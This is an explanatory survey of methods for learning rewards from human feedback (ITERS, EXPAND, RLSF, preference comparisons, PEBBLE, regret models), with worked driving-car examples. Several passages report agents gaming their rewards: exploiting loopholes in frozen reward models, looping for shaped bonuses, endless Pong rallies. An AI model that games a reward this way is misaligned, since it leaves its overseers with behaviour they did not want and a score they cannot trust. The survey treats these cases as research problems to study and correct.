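$$r_t = r_t^{\text{written}} - \lambda\,R_s(\text{steps } t-l+1 \text{ to } t)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The rounds continue until the user is satisfied or the program reaches a fixed limit.

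### What two marks do to the weaving car

The owner's car again drives for ten steps, earning +1 at each step, and changes lane at steps 4, 5 and 7. Let $\lambda = 2$, and suppose that after one mark the network outputs 1 for any five-step window with three lane changes and 0 for every other window.

The windows ending at step 7 (steps 3 to 7) and step 8 (steps 4 to 8) both contain all three changes. The window ending at step 9 starts after the change at step 4, so it doesn't. The agent therefore loses 2 points at each of steps 7 and 8. If the owner marks weaving again in the next round, the network's output rises to 2 and both penalties double.

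| Marks so far | Penalty at step 7 | Penalty at step 8 | Return of the weaving drive | Return of the smooth drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

The penalty distinguishes two drives that the written reward scored equally. However, it depends on the last five steps, while the agent in the highway experiment observes only current positions and speeds, so moments that look identical to it can carry different penalties. The agent can learn to change lanes less often overall, but it will struggle to learn that it may make two changes and should delay a third. Adding the last few actions to the state would remove this difficulty.

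### Three tasks with a simulated annotator

Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three tasks. In each one, a program marked stretches of episodes by a fixed rule, and they compared the resulting agent with an expert agent trained on a corrected reward. They ran each value of $\lambda$ with three random seeds.

| | Gridworld | Highway | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from the written reward | Penalty for turning | Penalty for lane changes | Cost of deliveries |
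| Marked stretch | Four turns in a row | More than two lane changes in five steps | More than five orders in seven days |
| Reason | The turning actions | The car's sideways position | A rule that counts orders |
| Rounds | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Values of $\lambda$ | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 |
| Best $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Average number of marks at the best $\lambda$ | 3 | 123.33 | 4.34 |

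In the 5-by-5 gridworld, the agent earned +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step forward and 0 for turning. Walking to a goal four squares away therefore gave a total of −3, so the agent spun on the spot instead. After three marks and with $\lambda = 0.1$, a network that predicts the count correctly subtracts about 0.3 points for each further step of spinning. Forty steps of spinning then lose more than 10 points, so walking to the goal becomes the better choice. ITERS matched the expert agent within the 50 rounds at $\lambda = 0.1$, but not at 0.01 or 0.05.

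The agent learned more slowly with the largest $\lambda$, 0.2, than with 0.1. Gajcin and colleagues suspect that a strong signal also discourages good behaviour, because every action brings a large penalty. This could happen if the network wrongly predicts marks for harmless stretches, since $\lambda$ also multiplies those errors. But an equal penalty on every step should help in this task, because the agent can end the penalties by reaching the goal. Uneven errors, such as penalties on the turns the agent needs to steer, would explain the result better. The researchers did not test either explanation.

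In the inventory task, an agent bought stock each day for two weeks to meet a random demand averaging 30 items. It earned money from sales, paid for the items and lost points when stock ran short, but deliveries were free. ITERS matched the expert agent at $\lambda$ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, reaching that level fastest at 0.5. This is a weak test of learning from marks because the reason given for the marks was the same rule that the simulated user applied. Someone who can write that rule could add it to the reward as a penalty and skip the marking.

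The highway task needed by far the most marks. Gajcin and colleagues attribute this to its continuous states and the many ways a car can weave. The type of reason probably contributed too, because in variants that keep the car's sideways position, the car always weaves between the same lanes, so each mark teaches the agent little about weaving elsewhere on the road. A rule that counted lane changes would have covered every lane at once. The total also includes overlapping windows. The simulated user would mark the drive in the example twice, for steps 3 to 7 and for steps 4 to 8, where a person would probably mark it once.

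On the highway, success for the ITERS agent meant changing lane about as rarely as the expert agent. Lane changes were plotted because reward normalisation had made the difference in overall return too small to see. This measure shows that the penalty discouraged lane changes, but a car that never changed lane would do well on it even if it collided with other cars or drove at an unsafe speed.

A real person would also have to do more work than the small number of marks suggests. With ten episodes per round, the gridworld user would have to watch 500 episodes to place three marks, unless they stopped early. Gajcin and colleagues hoped to run a study with real users, but no such study appears to have followed.

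The ITERS paper also does not compare the method with any other, arguing that earlier methods assume feedback that agrees with the written reward. But a method that learns a whole reward from pairwise comparisons doesn't need the written reward, so it could have served as a baseline. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later tested corrections learned from comparisons against several alternatives, but none of the alternatives used marks, and the annotators were simulated, as they were for ITERS. Neither study shows whether marks or comparisons repair a reward with less effort.

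### Reasons as extra training data

ITERS takes its use of reasons from EXPAND, a method designed for judgements of single actions. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. The trainer watches a replay, labels actions "good" or "bad", and draws boxes around the objects that matter, such as the stop sign that makes braking correct. The program makes several copies of each image and blurs everything outside the boxes to different degrees. The agent then learns to give each action the same value in the original and the blurred copies.

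The labels act directly on the agent's value estimates $Q(s,a)$. "Good" means that no other action should have a higher value. "Bad" means that the action should fall below the best alternative by at least a margin $m$:

$$Q(s,a) \le \max_{a' \neq a} Q(s,a') - m$$

Suppose the agent values accelerating at 7 and braking at 5, and $m = 1$. If the trainer labels accelerating "bad", the value of accelerating should be at most $5 - 1 = 4$, so the error is $7 - 4 = 3$. Under this reading, a label doesn't depend on how well the agent usually behaves. Guan and colleagues contrast this reading with COACH for that reason, though the dog study suggests trainers take the learner's usual behaviour into account.

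With a simulated trainer, EXPAND learned a taxi task and the Atari game *Pong* with 35% less data, but it was no better than plain labels in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Guan and colleagues also tried blurring whole images and cropping them at random, which didn't help and sometimes made the agent worse. This suggests the gain came from the trainer's reasons and not just from having more images. The ITERS experiments lack a similar control, so they don't show how much the reasons contributed.

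Guan and colleagues also tested EXPAND with people, who trained agents to play the driving game *Enduro* for up to 30 minutes per run. They gave 2,026 labels with boxes on average, compared with 2,405 plain labels in the same time. Adding boxes took little effort because software tracked the cars and lanes automatically, so trainers mostly had to deselect irrelevant objects. The agents that learned from boxes performed clearly better. The test had only three runs per method, but it is evidence from real people that giving a reason with each label can be worth the extra effort. But clicking on a car is much easier than writing a database query, so the result may not carry over to the rules in ITERS.

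### Why the penalty has to change the best policy

Adding terms to a reward can lead an agent to learn the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on an earlier paper of that name, describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at its goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so without discounting the bicycle gets the most reward by going back and forth forever, as in a praise cycle. Klassen also quotes researchers who saw this happen in a bicycle simulator, where the agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

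Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of addition that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each move:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the bicycle example, suppose the potential rises by 3 with each step along the road. A move forward still earns the 3-point bonus, but a move back now loses it, so going forward and back loses 2 points overall, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

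Over a whole episode, the potentials of all the states in between cancel out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the end state has potential 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Every route from the same start gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. A good potential, such as one that estimates how far each state is from the goal, can still speed up learning.

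This guarantee is an obstacle when the reward is misspecified. The owner's two drives start in the same state and both earn 10. Potential-based shaping would shift both returns equally, whatever potentials the designer chose, and leave them tied. A correction that favours the smooth drive therefore can't be potential-based. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of addition may change the best policy.

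ITERS needs this freedom, but it also loses the protection. A mistaken mark, or one that the network generalises too broadly, can make a good policy score lower than a bad one. For example, if the network subtracted more than 1 point at every step, the agent would have a reason to crash the car early, because a crash ends the episode and stops the penalties. The size of the penalty therefore matters a lot. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested potential-based and ordinary shaping terms on a humanoid robot. The potential-based terms made learning only slightly faster than the ordinary ones did, but they were much less sensitive to scaling. Gajcin and colleagues had to find $\lambda$ by trying several values. With a real user, they would have had no expert agent to show which value worked best.

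### Stretches that nobody marked

A stretch may be unmarked because the user approved of it, overlooked a fault in it, or never saw it. ITERS does not record which reason applies.

The network also needs examples with a count of 0. ITERS takes them from an agent that has fully trained on the written reward, before the user has judged anything. This is an odd source of harmless examples, because the agent probably has the fault that the user will object to. When a mark arrives, the program raises the count of any stored stretch that matches it on the features in the user's reason, and leaves the rest at 0. If the user marks weaving between lanes 1 and 2 and names the car's position, any recorded weaving between lanes 3 and 4 still counts as harmless. After the initial examples, only marked stretches and their variants enter the data, so an episode that the user watched and liked adds nothing.

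This wastes information when the user is attentive. Suppose that 20% of stretches are bad, and that the user marks 70% of the bad ones they watch and never marks a good one. The chance that a watched but unmarked stretch is bad is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8} \approx 0.07$$

The probability that an unmarked stretch is bad is still 0.2 if the user never saw it. If the user watched it but notices only one bad stretch in ten, the probability falls only to 0.18, so the missing mark is hardly evidence of approval. To learn from unmarked behaviour, a system would have to record what the user watched and estimate how often they miss a fault.

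*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin et al., 2014) includes the trainer's habits, such as what their silence means, in the learning rule for live teaching. Its algorithms learned a simple task faster than algorithms that treated feedback as a number. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends the idea to a person's choice of feedback type. If a person could have corrected a robot but switched it off instead, that choice is evidence about what they want. Similarly, if a user watches ten episodes and marks one, their decision not to mark the other nine is also evidence.

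### Learning a safety cost from unsafe segments

Collecting a label for every segment also resolves the ambiguity. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) show the annotator a whole trajectory, cut it into segments of equal length, and ask whether each one was safe. A segment counts as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The annotator therefore labels safe segments explicitly, but can still overlook a danger.

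Their method, RLSF, keeps the reward and learns a separate cost $c$, which is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected cost stays within a limit:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le c_{\max}$$

The training algorithm raises the weight of the cost when the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it when the agent is below the limit. The designer has to choose the limit but doesn't have to search for a fixed $\lambda$.

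The difficulty is to work out which steps made a segment unsafe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so the natural approach is to multiply the steps' probabilities of being safe. For long segments, the product shrinks to almost nothing. With 500 steps that are each 99% likely to be safe, it is less than 1%, and training becomes unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier on the steps. If a state-action pair occurs $d_g$ times in safe segments and $d_b$ times in unsafe ones, the best estimate under this scheme is

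$$p^{\text{safe}} = \frac{d_g}{d_g + d_b}$$

and the cost is 1 when $p^{\text{safe}}$ is below one half.

This makes the agent too cautious. For example, a car may wait behind a lorry before overtaking. Waiting is harmless, but if it occurs in 20 safe segments and in 30 that end with a risky overtake, $p^{\text{safe}}$ is 0.4 and the agent learns to avoid waiting. If the labels are correct, the agent can't mistake an unsafe state for a safe one, because an unsafe state never appears in a safe segment. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the limit under the learned cost is also within it under the true cost. The proof assumes that the feedback covers every state and that the labels are correct, so a person who overlooks a danger weakens the guarantee.

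Shorter segments reduce the excess caution but require more labels. Even one-step segments wouldn't capture the car owner's complaint, because RLSF assumes that each state-action pair is safe or unsafe on its own. The ITERS network can represent the complaint because it takes the entire window as input.

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 benchmark tasks, with labels from a script that had access to the true cost rather than from a human. On seven of them, it came within about 80% of the performance of the best run by an agent with access to the true cost. On a two-legged walking task with a speed limit, RLSF received one label per episode. It achieved an average return of 2,783 and broke the limit in 0.05% of steps, compared with 2,947 and 0.16% for the best run with the known cost. On a task where a car drives in circles within a boundary, its return was 9.4 compared with 14.3, which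 the researchers attribute to excess caution. Relaxing the limit improved the result but gave up the safety guarantee.

The simulated driving tasks needed a label for every step, because an untrained driver was so dangerous that any longer segment would have been unsafe, leaving the classifier with no safe examples. A script can label every step, but few people would want to do so by hand. RLSF reduces this burden by showing the annotator only trajectories that contain enough unfamiliar states. In a comparison of selection methods, selecting trajectories this way led to better results with about 1,950 queries than random or uncertainty-based selection did with 2,000. It also lowers the risk that new misbehaviour goes unseen, whereas ITERS shows the user the highest-scoring episodes whether or not they contain anything new.

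A cost learned from one agent can be used to train another. Chirra and colleagues learned costs from a simple point-shaped robot and used them to train a four-legged one, without further feedback. They had removed information about the robot's own body from the input, so the cost depended only on its surroundings. On the circle task, the four-legged robot broke the limit less often than one trained with the true cost (0.18% of steps compared with 0.63%), but its return was lower (2.00 compared with 2.69).

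### Telling the agent what to do instead

Marking bad behaviour teaches the agent what to avoid, but the agent has to find an alternative by trial and error. In the gridworld, it could escape the penalty for four turns in a row by turning three times, stepping forward and repeating this forever. It would then lose 1 point every four steps without reaching the goal. Over a long episode, walking to the goal scores better, so the written reward steers the agent towards it. Without the reward for arriving or the penalty for moving, the user would have to mark one way of wasting time after another.

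Penalties are therefore most useful when the written reward is what Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call "overly optimistic", meaning that it is never too low for any step. Their training objective favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one. But some written rewards are too low for good behaviour. The one in their diabetes task counts the cost of treatment so heavily that it penalises the policies that are best for the patient's health. A user who can only mark faults could still discourage neglect, but would have no direct way to reward good treatment. ITERS has a related problem. Its counts only ever rise, so a user who has made a penalty too strong can't use a mark to weaken it.

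A correction gives more information than a mark. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as an improved version of a flawed trajectory, which a person can supply by naming a better action or by pushing a robot into the right position. A correction also provides a comparison, since the corrected version is better than the original. *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (2024) combines such corrections with a flawed written reward and doesn't assume that the person always knows the best action. Corrections are harder to give than marks, because the annotator has to know what the agent should have done. They are still easier to give than a demonstration of the whole task, especially when the agent's body differs from a human one.

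*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) presents a method that learns safety constraints from corrections a user makes while the robot is moving. The method needs only a finite number of corrections and can detect when none of the constraints it can represent matches what the user wants. ITERS has no such test, so if a fault keeps coming back, the user can't tell whether the penalty is too weak or the network can't recognise the fault.

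Recent systems that use language models to write rewards mostly collect human judgements in other forms. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes 14 reward-design methods, and none of them has people mark stretches of an episode. One of these methods, REvolve, asks people to choose between videos, ranks rewards by their choices, and adds their written criticism to the language model's prompt. In the interactive version of Text2Reward, a person watches a video and types comments. A written comment can identify the bad behaviour, explain what is wrong with it and suggest a correction. In one example in the paper, a robot lifts a cube to the right height and immediately drops it, and the advice is to increase the reward for holding on. The language model then has to turn that advice into code, whereas ITERS learns a penalty from the marked steps themselves.

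## Learning a reward from comparisons between two clips

A person comparing two clips only has to pick the better one, which takes a few seconds. They don't have to locate a fault, explain it or rate it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on simulated robotics tasks and Atari games with these choices as the only source of reward. Most later methods that learn from comparisons build on their design.

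The method was designed to limit how much behaviour people have to judge. An agent may need thousands of hours of play to learn an Atari game, and nobody can react to all of it the way a COACH trainer does. The annotator's comparisons therefore train a reward model, which scores every step. In the Atari experiments, people compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, or about 275,000 steps. The agent took 50 million steps, so people judged roughly half a percent of them.

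### Three processes at once

The method consists of three processes that run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to collect more predicted reward.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips from the agent's trajectories and sends them to an annotator.
3. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far.

The processes run asynchronously, so the agent never has to stop for an answer, but the reward it is maximising keeps changing while it learns. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, the family that includes COACH's update, because they tolerate a changing reward.

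Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The two clips in a pair usually start from different situations, but they can come from the same episode. The annotator can choose either clip, call them equally good, or answer "can't tell". The program discards the "can't tell" answers.

The annotators were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They had instructions to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in the clips. They played each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips from it.

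In the robotics tasks, the program collected a quarter of all comparisons at the start of training, when the agent moved at random. The rate then fell gradually, reaching half its initial value after two million steps. This schedule gave the reward model a reasonable start and left some labels for behaviour that the agent had yet to discover. The researchers also removed clues about the task. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen, and they no longer ended an episode when a robot fell over, because the ending would have given the agent information about its goal.

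### What one choice does to the weaving car

The reward model $\hat{r}$ gives each step a number. As with the returns of the owner's two drives, the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two clips' totals into a probability, an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model. For clips $A$ and $B$,

$$\hat{P}(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in A}\hat{r}_t - \sum_{t \in B}\hat{r}_t\Big)$$

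where $A \succ B$ means that the annotator prefers $A$. Chess ratings work in the same way: the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

Let $A$ be five steps of the owner's smooth drive and $B$ be steps 3 to 7 of the weaving drive, with lane changes at steps 4, 5 and 7. Suppose the reward model currently gives 1 point for each step that stays in lane and two thirds of a point for each lane change. Then $A$ gets 5 points and $B$ gets 4, so the model predicts that the owner will choose $A$ with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$.

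The owner does choose it. The *cross-entropy loss* measures how badly the model predicted this answer:

$$\text{loss} = -\mu_A \ln \hat{P}(A \succ B) - \mu_B \ln \hat{P}(B \succ A)$$

The label $(\mu_A, \mu_B)$ is (1, 0) if the annotator chooses $A$, (0, 1) if they choose $B$, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Here the loss is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$. It would have been 0.693 if the model had given both clips the same total, and almost 0 if it had given the annotator's choice a probability close to 1.

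To reduce the loss, training raises the predicted reward for every step of the smooth clip and lowers it for every step of the swerving clip. The size of the push on each step is the probability that the model gave to the wrong answer, $1 - 0.731 = 0.269$. Steps 3 and 6 of the swerving clip, where the car stayed in its lane, get the same downward push as the three lane changes, because the owner's choice doesn't show which steps were bad.

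The model can still recover some of this information, because it must give similar steps similar scores. Staying in lane occurs five times in the smooth clip and twice in the swerving one, so its score gets a net upward push of $3 \times 0.269$. Changing lane occurs three times, all in the swerving clip, so its score gets an equal downward push. If the algorithm moves each score by a tenth of its push, the score for staying rises from 1 to 1.08 and the score for changing falls from 0.67 to 0.59. The predicted probability of the owner's choice then rises to 0.82.

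This works only if nothing else differs between the clips. If a lorry was in view throughout the swerving clip but not in the smooth one, the model could lower its score for lorries and fit the answer just as well. It would need more comparisons, such as ones with smooth driving near lorries or weaving on an empty road, to find the real cause. In ITERS, the user could have ruled out the lorry with a single mark that gave the car's sideways position as the reason.

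Another problem would remain even with more comparisons. The owner accepts two lane changes in five steps but objects to three. A model that scores each step separately and adds up the scores has to penalize every lane change, including the ones the owner accepts. Christiano and colleagues mention that a network with memory could address this by letting the reward depend on the whole sequence of observations. Their Atari reward model took four consecutive observations as input, too few to cover the five steps in this example.

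Annotators also make mistakes, even when the difference between the clips is obvious. The method therefore assumes that 10% of answers are random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up from an overlapping team, write the adjusted probability as

$$\hat{P}_e = 0.9\,\hat{P} + 0.05$$

This gives the owner's choice a probability of 0.708 instead of 0.731, which is a small change. The allowance matters much more when an answer is surprising. If the model puts one clip 10 points ahead and the annotator picks the other, the loss is about 10 without the allowance and 3 with it, so a single mistaken answer distorts the reward model less.

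Christiano and colleagues trained an *ensemble* of three reward models, each on its own random sample of the labels, and averaged their outputs. Before averaging, they rescaled each model's output to a mean of zero and a fixed spread, because comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. To choose pairs of clips for comparison, they drew ten times as many as they needed and kept those on which the models disagreed most.

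### From walking robots to backflips

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, but improved less steadily. Human labels were usually half as efficient to just as efficient as labels from a simulated annotator.

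With 1,400 simulated labels, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave points for behaviour that usually comes just before success. On one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, agents trained on human labels did clearly better than those trained on simulated ones. The instructions had asked people to prefer clips where the robot stood upright, which turned out to be useful guidance.

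Atari games were harder. With 3,300 simulated labels, agents came close to the standard result on *BeamRider* and *Pong*, but on *Breakout* and *Space Invaders* they never matched it. The 5,500 human labels often worked about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. In *Q\*bert*, the agent with human labels failed to finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game *Enduro*, the agent with human labels beat one that used the true score. The agent using the true score rarely overtook anyone by chance, so it had little to learn from, while people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking.

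Each result with human labels comes from a single run, which weakens these comparisons. One of the authors gave the labels for two of the robotics tasks.

The method is meant to teach behaviour that has no written reward. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and an *Enduro* agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The authors made these comparisons too, and judged the results by watching them.

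Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run with 5,000 labels needed about five hours of human labour, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and $25 of computing.

### What happened when the researchers removed parts

Christiano and colleagues repeated the experiments with simulated labels and changed one part of the method at a time. In one variant, they collected every label at the start of training. The reward model then learned only part of what mattered, and maximizing this partial reward led to strange behaviour. In *Pong*, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A single comparison between a rally and a winning shot, collected later in training, could have started to correct this.

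Ibarz and colleagues later showed that even a well-trained reward model has this weakness. They took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents exploited loopholes in the reward models, so their predicted reward rose sharply while their game score collapsed. When labelling continued during training, annotators could mark down such behaviour as soon as it became common, and the researchers saw no lasting exploitation.

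Christiano and colleagues also tried replacing clips with single frames in the robotics tasks. Performance fell considerably, and they would have needed many more comparisons to make up for it. Longer clips taught the model more per clip but less per frame. People took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer a question. With very short clips, they spent most of this time working out what was going on, so a slightly longer clip added almost no time. Beyond a certain length, the time grew in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true.

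Another experiment compared absolute labels with relative ones. The simulated annotator gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the model learned to predict that number instead of a choice. Comparisons worked much better in the robotics tasks, even though exact totals contain more information, since they also show which clip has the higher reward. This is probably because rewards in those tasks vary widely in size, which makes the totals hard to predict. In Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

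The experiment involved no human scores, so it provides little evidence about the researchers' main reason for using comparisons, which was that people gave them more consistently than scores. The researchers report this from experience and give no measurements. The experiment does show that comparisons can be easier to learn from than scores, even when the scores are perfect.

### Adding demonstrations

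Learning from comparisons is slow. Each choice between two clips provides at most one bit of information, and Ibarz and colleagues assumed that a person makes 750 choices an hour. If the agent explores only by chance, many of those choices are also wasted on clips in which nothing important happens. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game where the player has to survive a long series of traps before scoring, agents that learned only from comparisons made no progress.

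Ibarz and colleagues therefore began with demonstrations. An expert played each of nine Atari games for a few episodes, and the agent first learned to imitate the expert. It then trained with a reward model learned from comparisons while continuing to learn from the demonstrations. In some experiments, the program generated extra labels by pairing clips of the early agent with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better.

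About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They helped most in games that require a lot of exploration, but made performance worse in *Enduro*, where the trained agents outperformed the human expert. The agents also outperformed the expert in *Pong*. Imitation alone could not have achieved this in either game.

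Most of these experiments used simulated labels. With real annotators, performance was usually similar but clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. People gave the wrong answer in 5% to 10% of cases, which had little effect except in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Their preferences also differed from the game's score. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they penalized deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive.

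The size of a reward was also difficult to learn. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label when it loses to a clip worth 11 as when it loses to one worth 100. The model can learn the difference only if its training data also includes clips worth something in between. In *Seaquest*, this made it hard to learn how much more valuable it is to bring rescued divers to the surface than to shoot another enemy.

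### Reusing old experience

Policy-gradient methods can handle a changing reward because they learn from fresh experience and then discard it, but this wastes a lot of data. Other algorithms store past steps with their rewards and learn from them many times, but the stored rewards become outdated whenever the reward model changes. In the car example, a lane change stored with a reward of 0.67 should have a reward of only 0.59 after the owner's choice.

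Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, solved this by recalculating every stored reward after each update of the reward model. They also changed what happens before the first question. An untrained robot twitches at random, and a person can hardly say which of two twitching robots is better. PEBBLE therefore lets the agent explore on its own first, with a temporary reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

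$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state among those the agent has already visited. If even that state is far away, the agent has found something new. After this phase, the annotator can compare clips with a wider range of behaviour.

On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched an agent given the true reward after 1,400 comparisons from a simulated annotator. The researchers' own version of the 2017 method did not match its corresponding true-reward agent. In tests on a four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards greatly improved performance, and the exploration phase improved it further. As in the 2017 experiments, longer clips worked better than single steps.

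Lee and colleagues also labelled some comparisons themselves. They taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900. This wasn't a controlled comparison, but the figures suggest a large reduction in the number needed. In another test, an agent trained on the benchmark's written reward achieved the maximum score while walking on only one of its two legs. When trained on 200 human comparisons instead, it learned to walk on both.

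### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

All these methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In one of the two clips they describe, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash ends up with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because its car hasn't lost any points yet, but most people would surely prefer the second.

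Knox and colleagues propose that people judge *regret*, which is how much return the agent's decisions have thrown away. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. In a world without chance, the regret of a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_k$ is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_k)\Big)$$

Regret is 0 if every action in the clip was the best available. The probability of preferring one clip to the other is again a logistic function, but of the difference in their regret.

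*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) offers a third account, in which people add the reward in the clip to the value they expect from its final state. That expected value depends on their beliefs about what will happen next, which may be wrong.

To see how the accounts differ, suppose the car loses 5 points for a scrape and 100 for a crash, and nothing else affects the score. Suppose also that the viewer knows the correct values. The table includes a third clip, in which a car scrapes the wall on a clear road because of careless driving.

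| | Heading for a crash | Unavoidable scrape | Careless scrape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the first state | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Reward during the clip | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Value of the final state | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score by summed reward** | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| **Score by reward plus final value** | −100 | −5 | −5 |
| **Score by regret (with a minus sign)** | −100 | 0 | −5 |

Summed reward favours the car that is about to crash. The other two accounts put it last, but only regret distinguishes the careless driver from the one who made the best of a bad situation. Summed reward and regret can disagree about clips, but they predict the same choices between complete episodes that have the same start and involve no chance, such as the owner's two whole drives.

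Knox and colleagues tested two of these accounts, summed reward and regret, with people. Participants learned a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, with rewards expressed in dollars, and then compared short clips of it. The final data contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Giving each clip a 50% chance of being preferred would produce a loss of 0.69. Summed reward had a loss of 0.62 and regret 0.57, which means they gave people's answers a typical probability of about 54% and 57%. Regret fits better, but both accounts leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

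When labels were scarce, in sets of about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model, while with 181 or more comparisons both always did. The researchers had designed the game so that people could easily spot bad behaviour but would struggle to find the best route, which should have put the regret model at a disadvantage. But the participants had learned the exact reward and passed a comprehension test, so they knew far more about the task than a contractor who has read two sentences about it.

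Summed reward also has a theoretical weakness when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent can take 0 points for certain or gamble on an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 points on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the agent should refuse. With either prize, an annotator who always picks the higher total ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, so even an infinite number of answers couldn't show whether the agent should gamble. Occasional errors would help if people made them more often when the totals were close, because the error rate would then reveal the size of the difference. An annotator who judges by regret can show which choice is better without making errors, because they prefer the right decision even when it turns out badly.

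If people do judge by regret, it may seem odd that the standard method works so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, explain why. The function that fits such choices is the *optimal advantage*, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ and then acts as well as possible. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in every state and negative for all others. The standard method treats the optimal advantage as a reward. An agent that maximises it will still choose the best action everywhere, because any other action gives a negative reward and no later reward can be positive to make up for it. This is the same as potential-based shaping with $V^*$ as the potential, which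 makes learning easier.

This holds exactly only if the model has learned the function without error. If it scores the best actions slightly above 0 in some states, the agent may find a loop with a positive total and repeat it forever, as in a praise cycle. Knox and colleagues consider it simpler and safer to skip reinforcement learning and take the action with the highest learned score in each state, as TAMER does. Their experiments used simulated preferences that followed the regret account, so the results show what would happen if people judged by regret but are not evidence that people do.

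*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) trains the policy directly from the comparisons, without learning a separate score. When the agent is also rewarded for keeping its behaviour varied, the optimal advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the best policy. The method replaces the reward in the preference formula with this logarithm and adjusts the policy until it predicts people's choices. In the owner's example, choosing the smooth clip would make its actions more probable and the swerving clip's actions less probable.

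*SP3O* (2026), which also learns without a reward model, proposes an account of preferences that falls between summed reward and regret. It assumes that viewers understand how the current policy tends to behave and can guess what will happen after the clip ends. Unlike the regret account, it doesn't require them to know the best possible behaviour.

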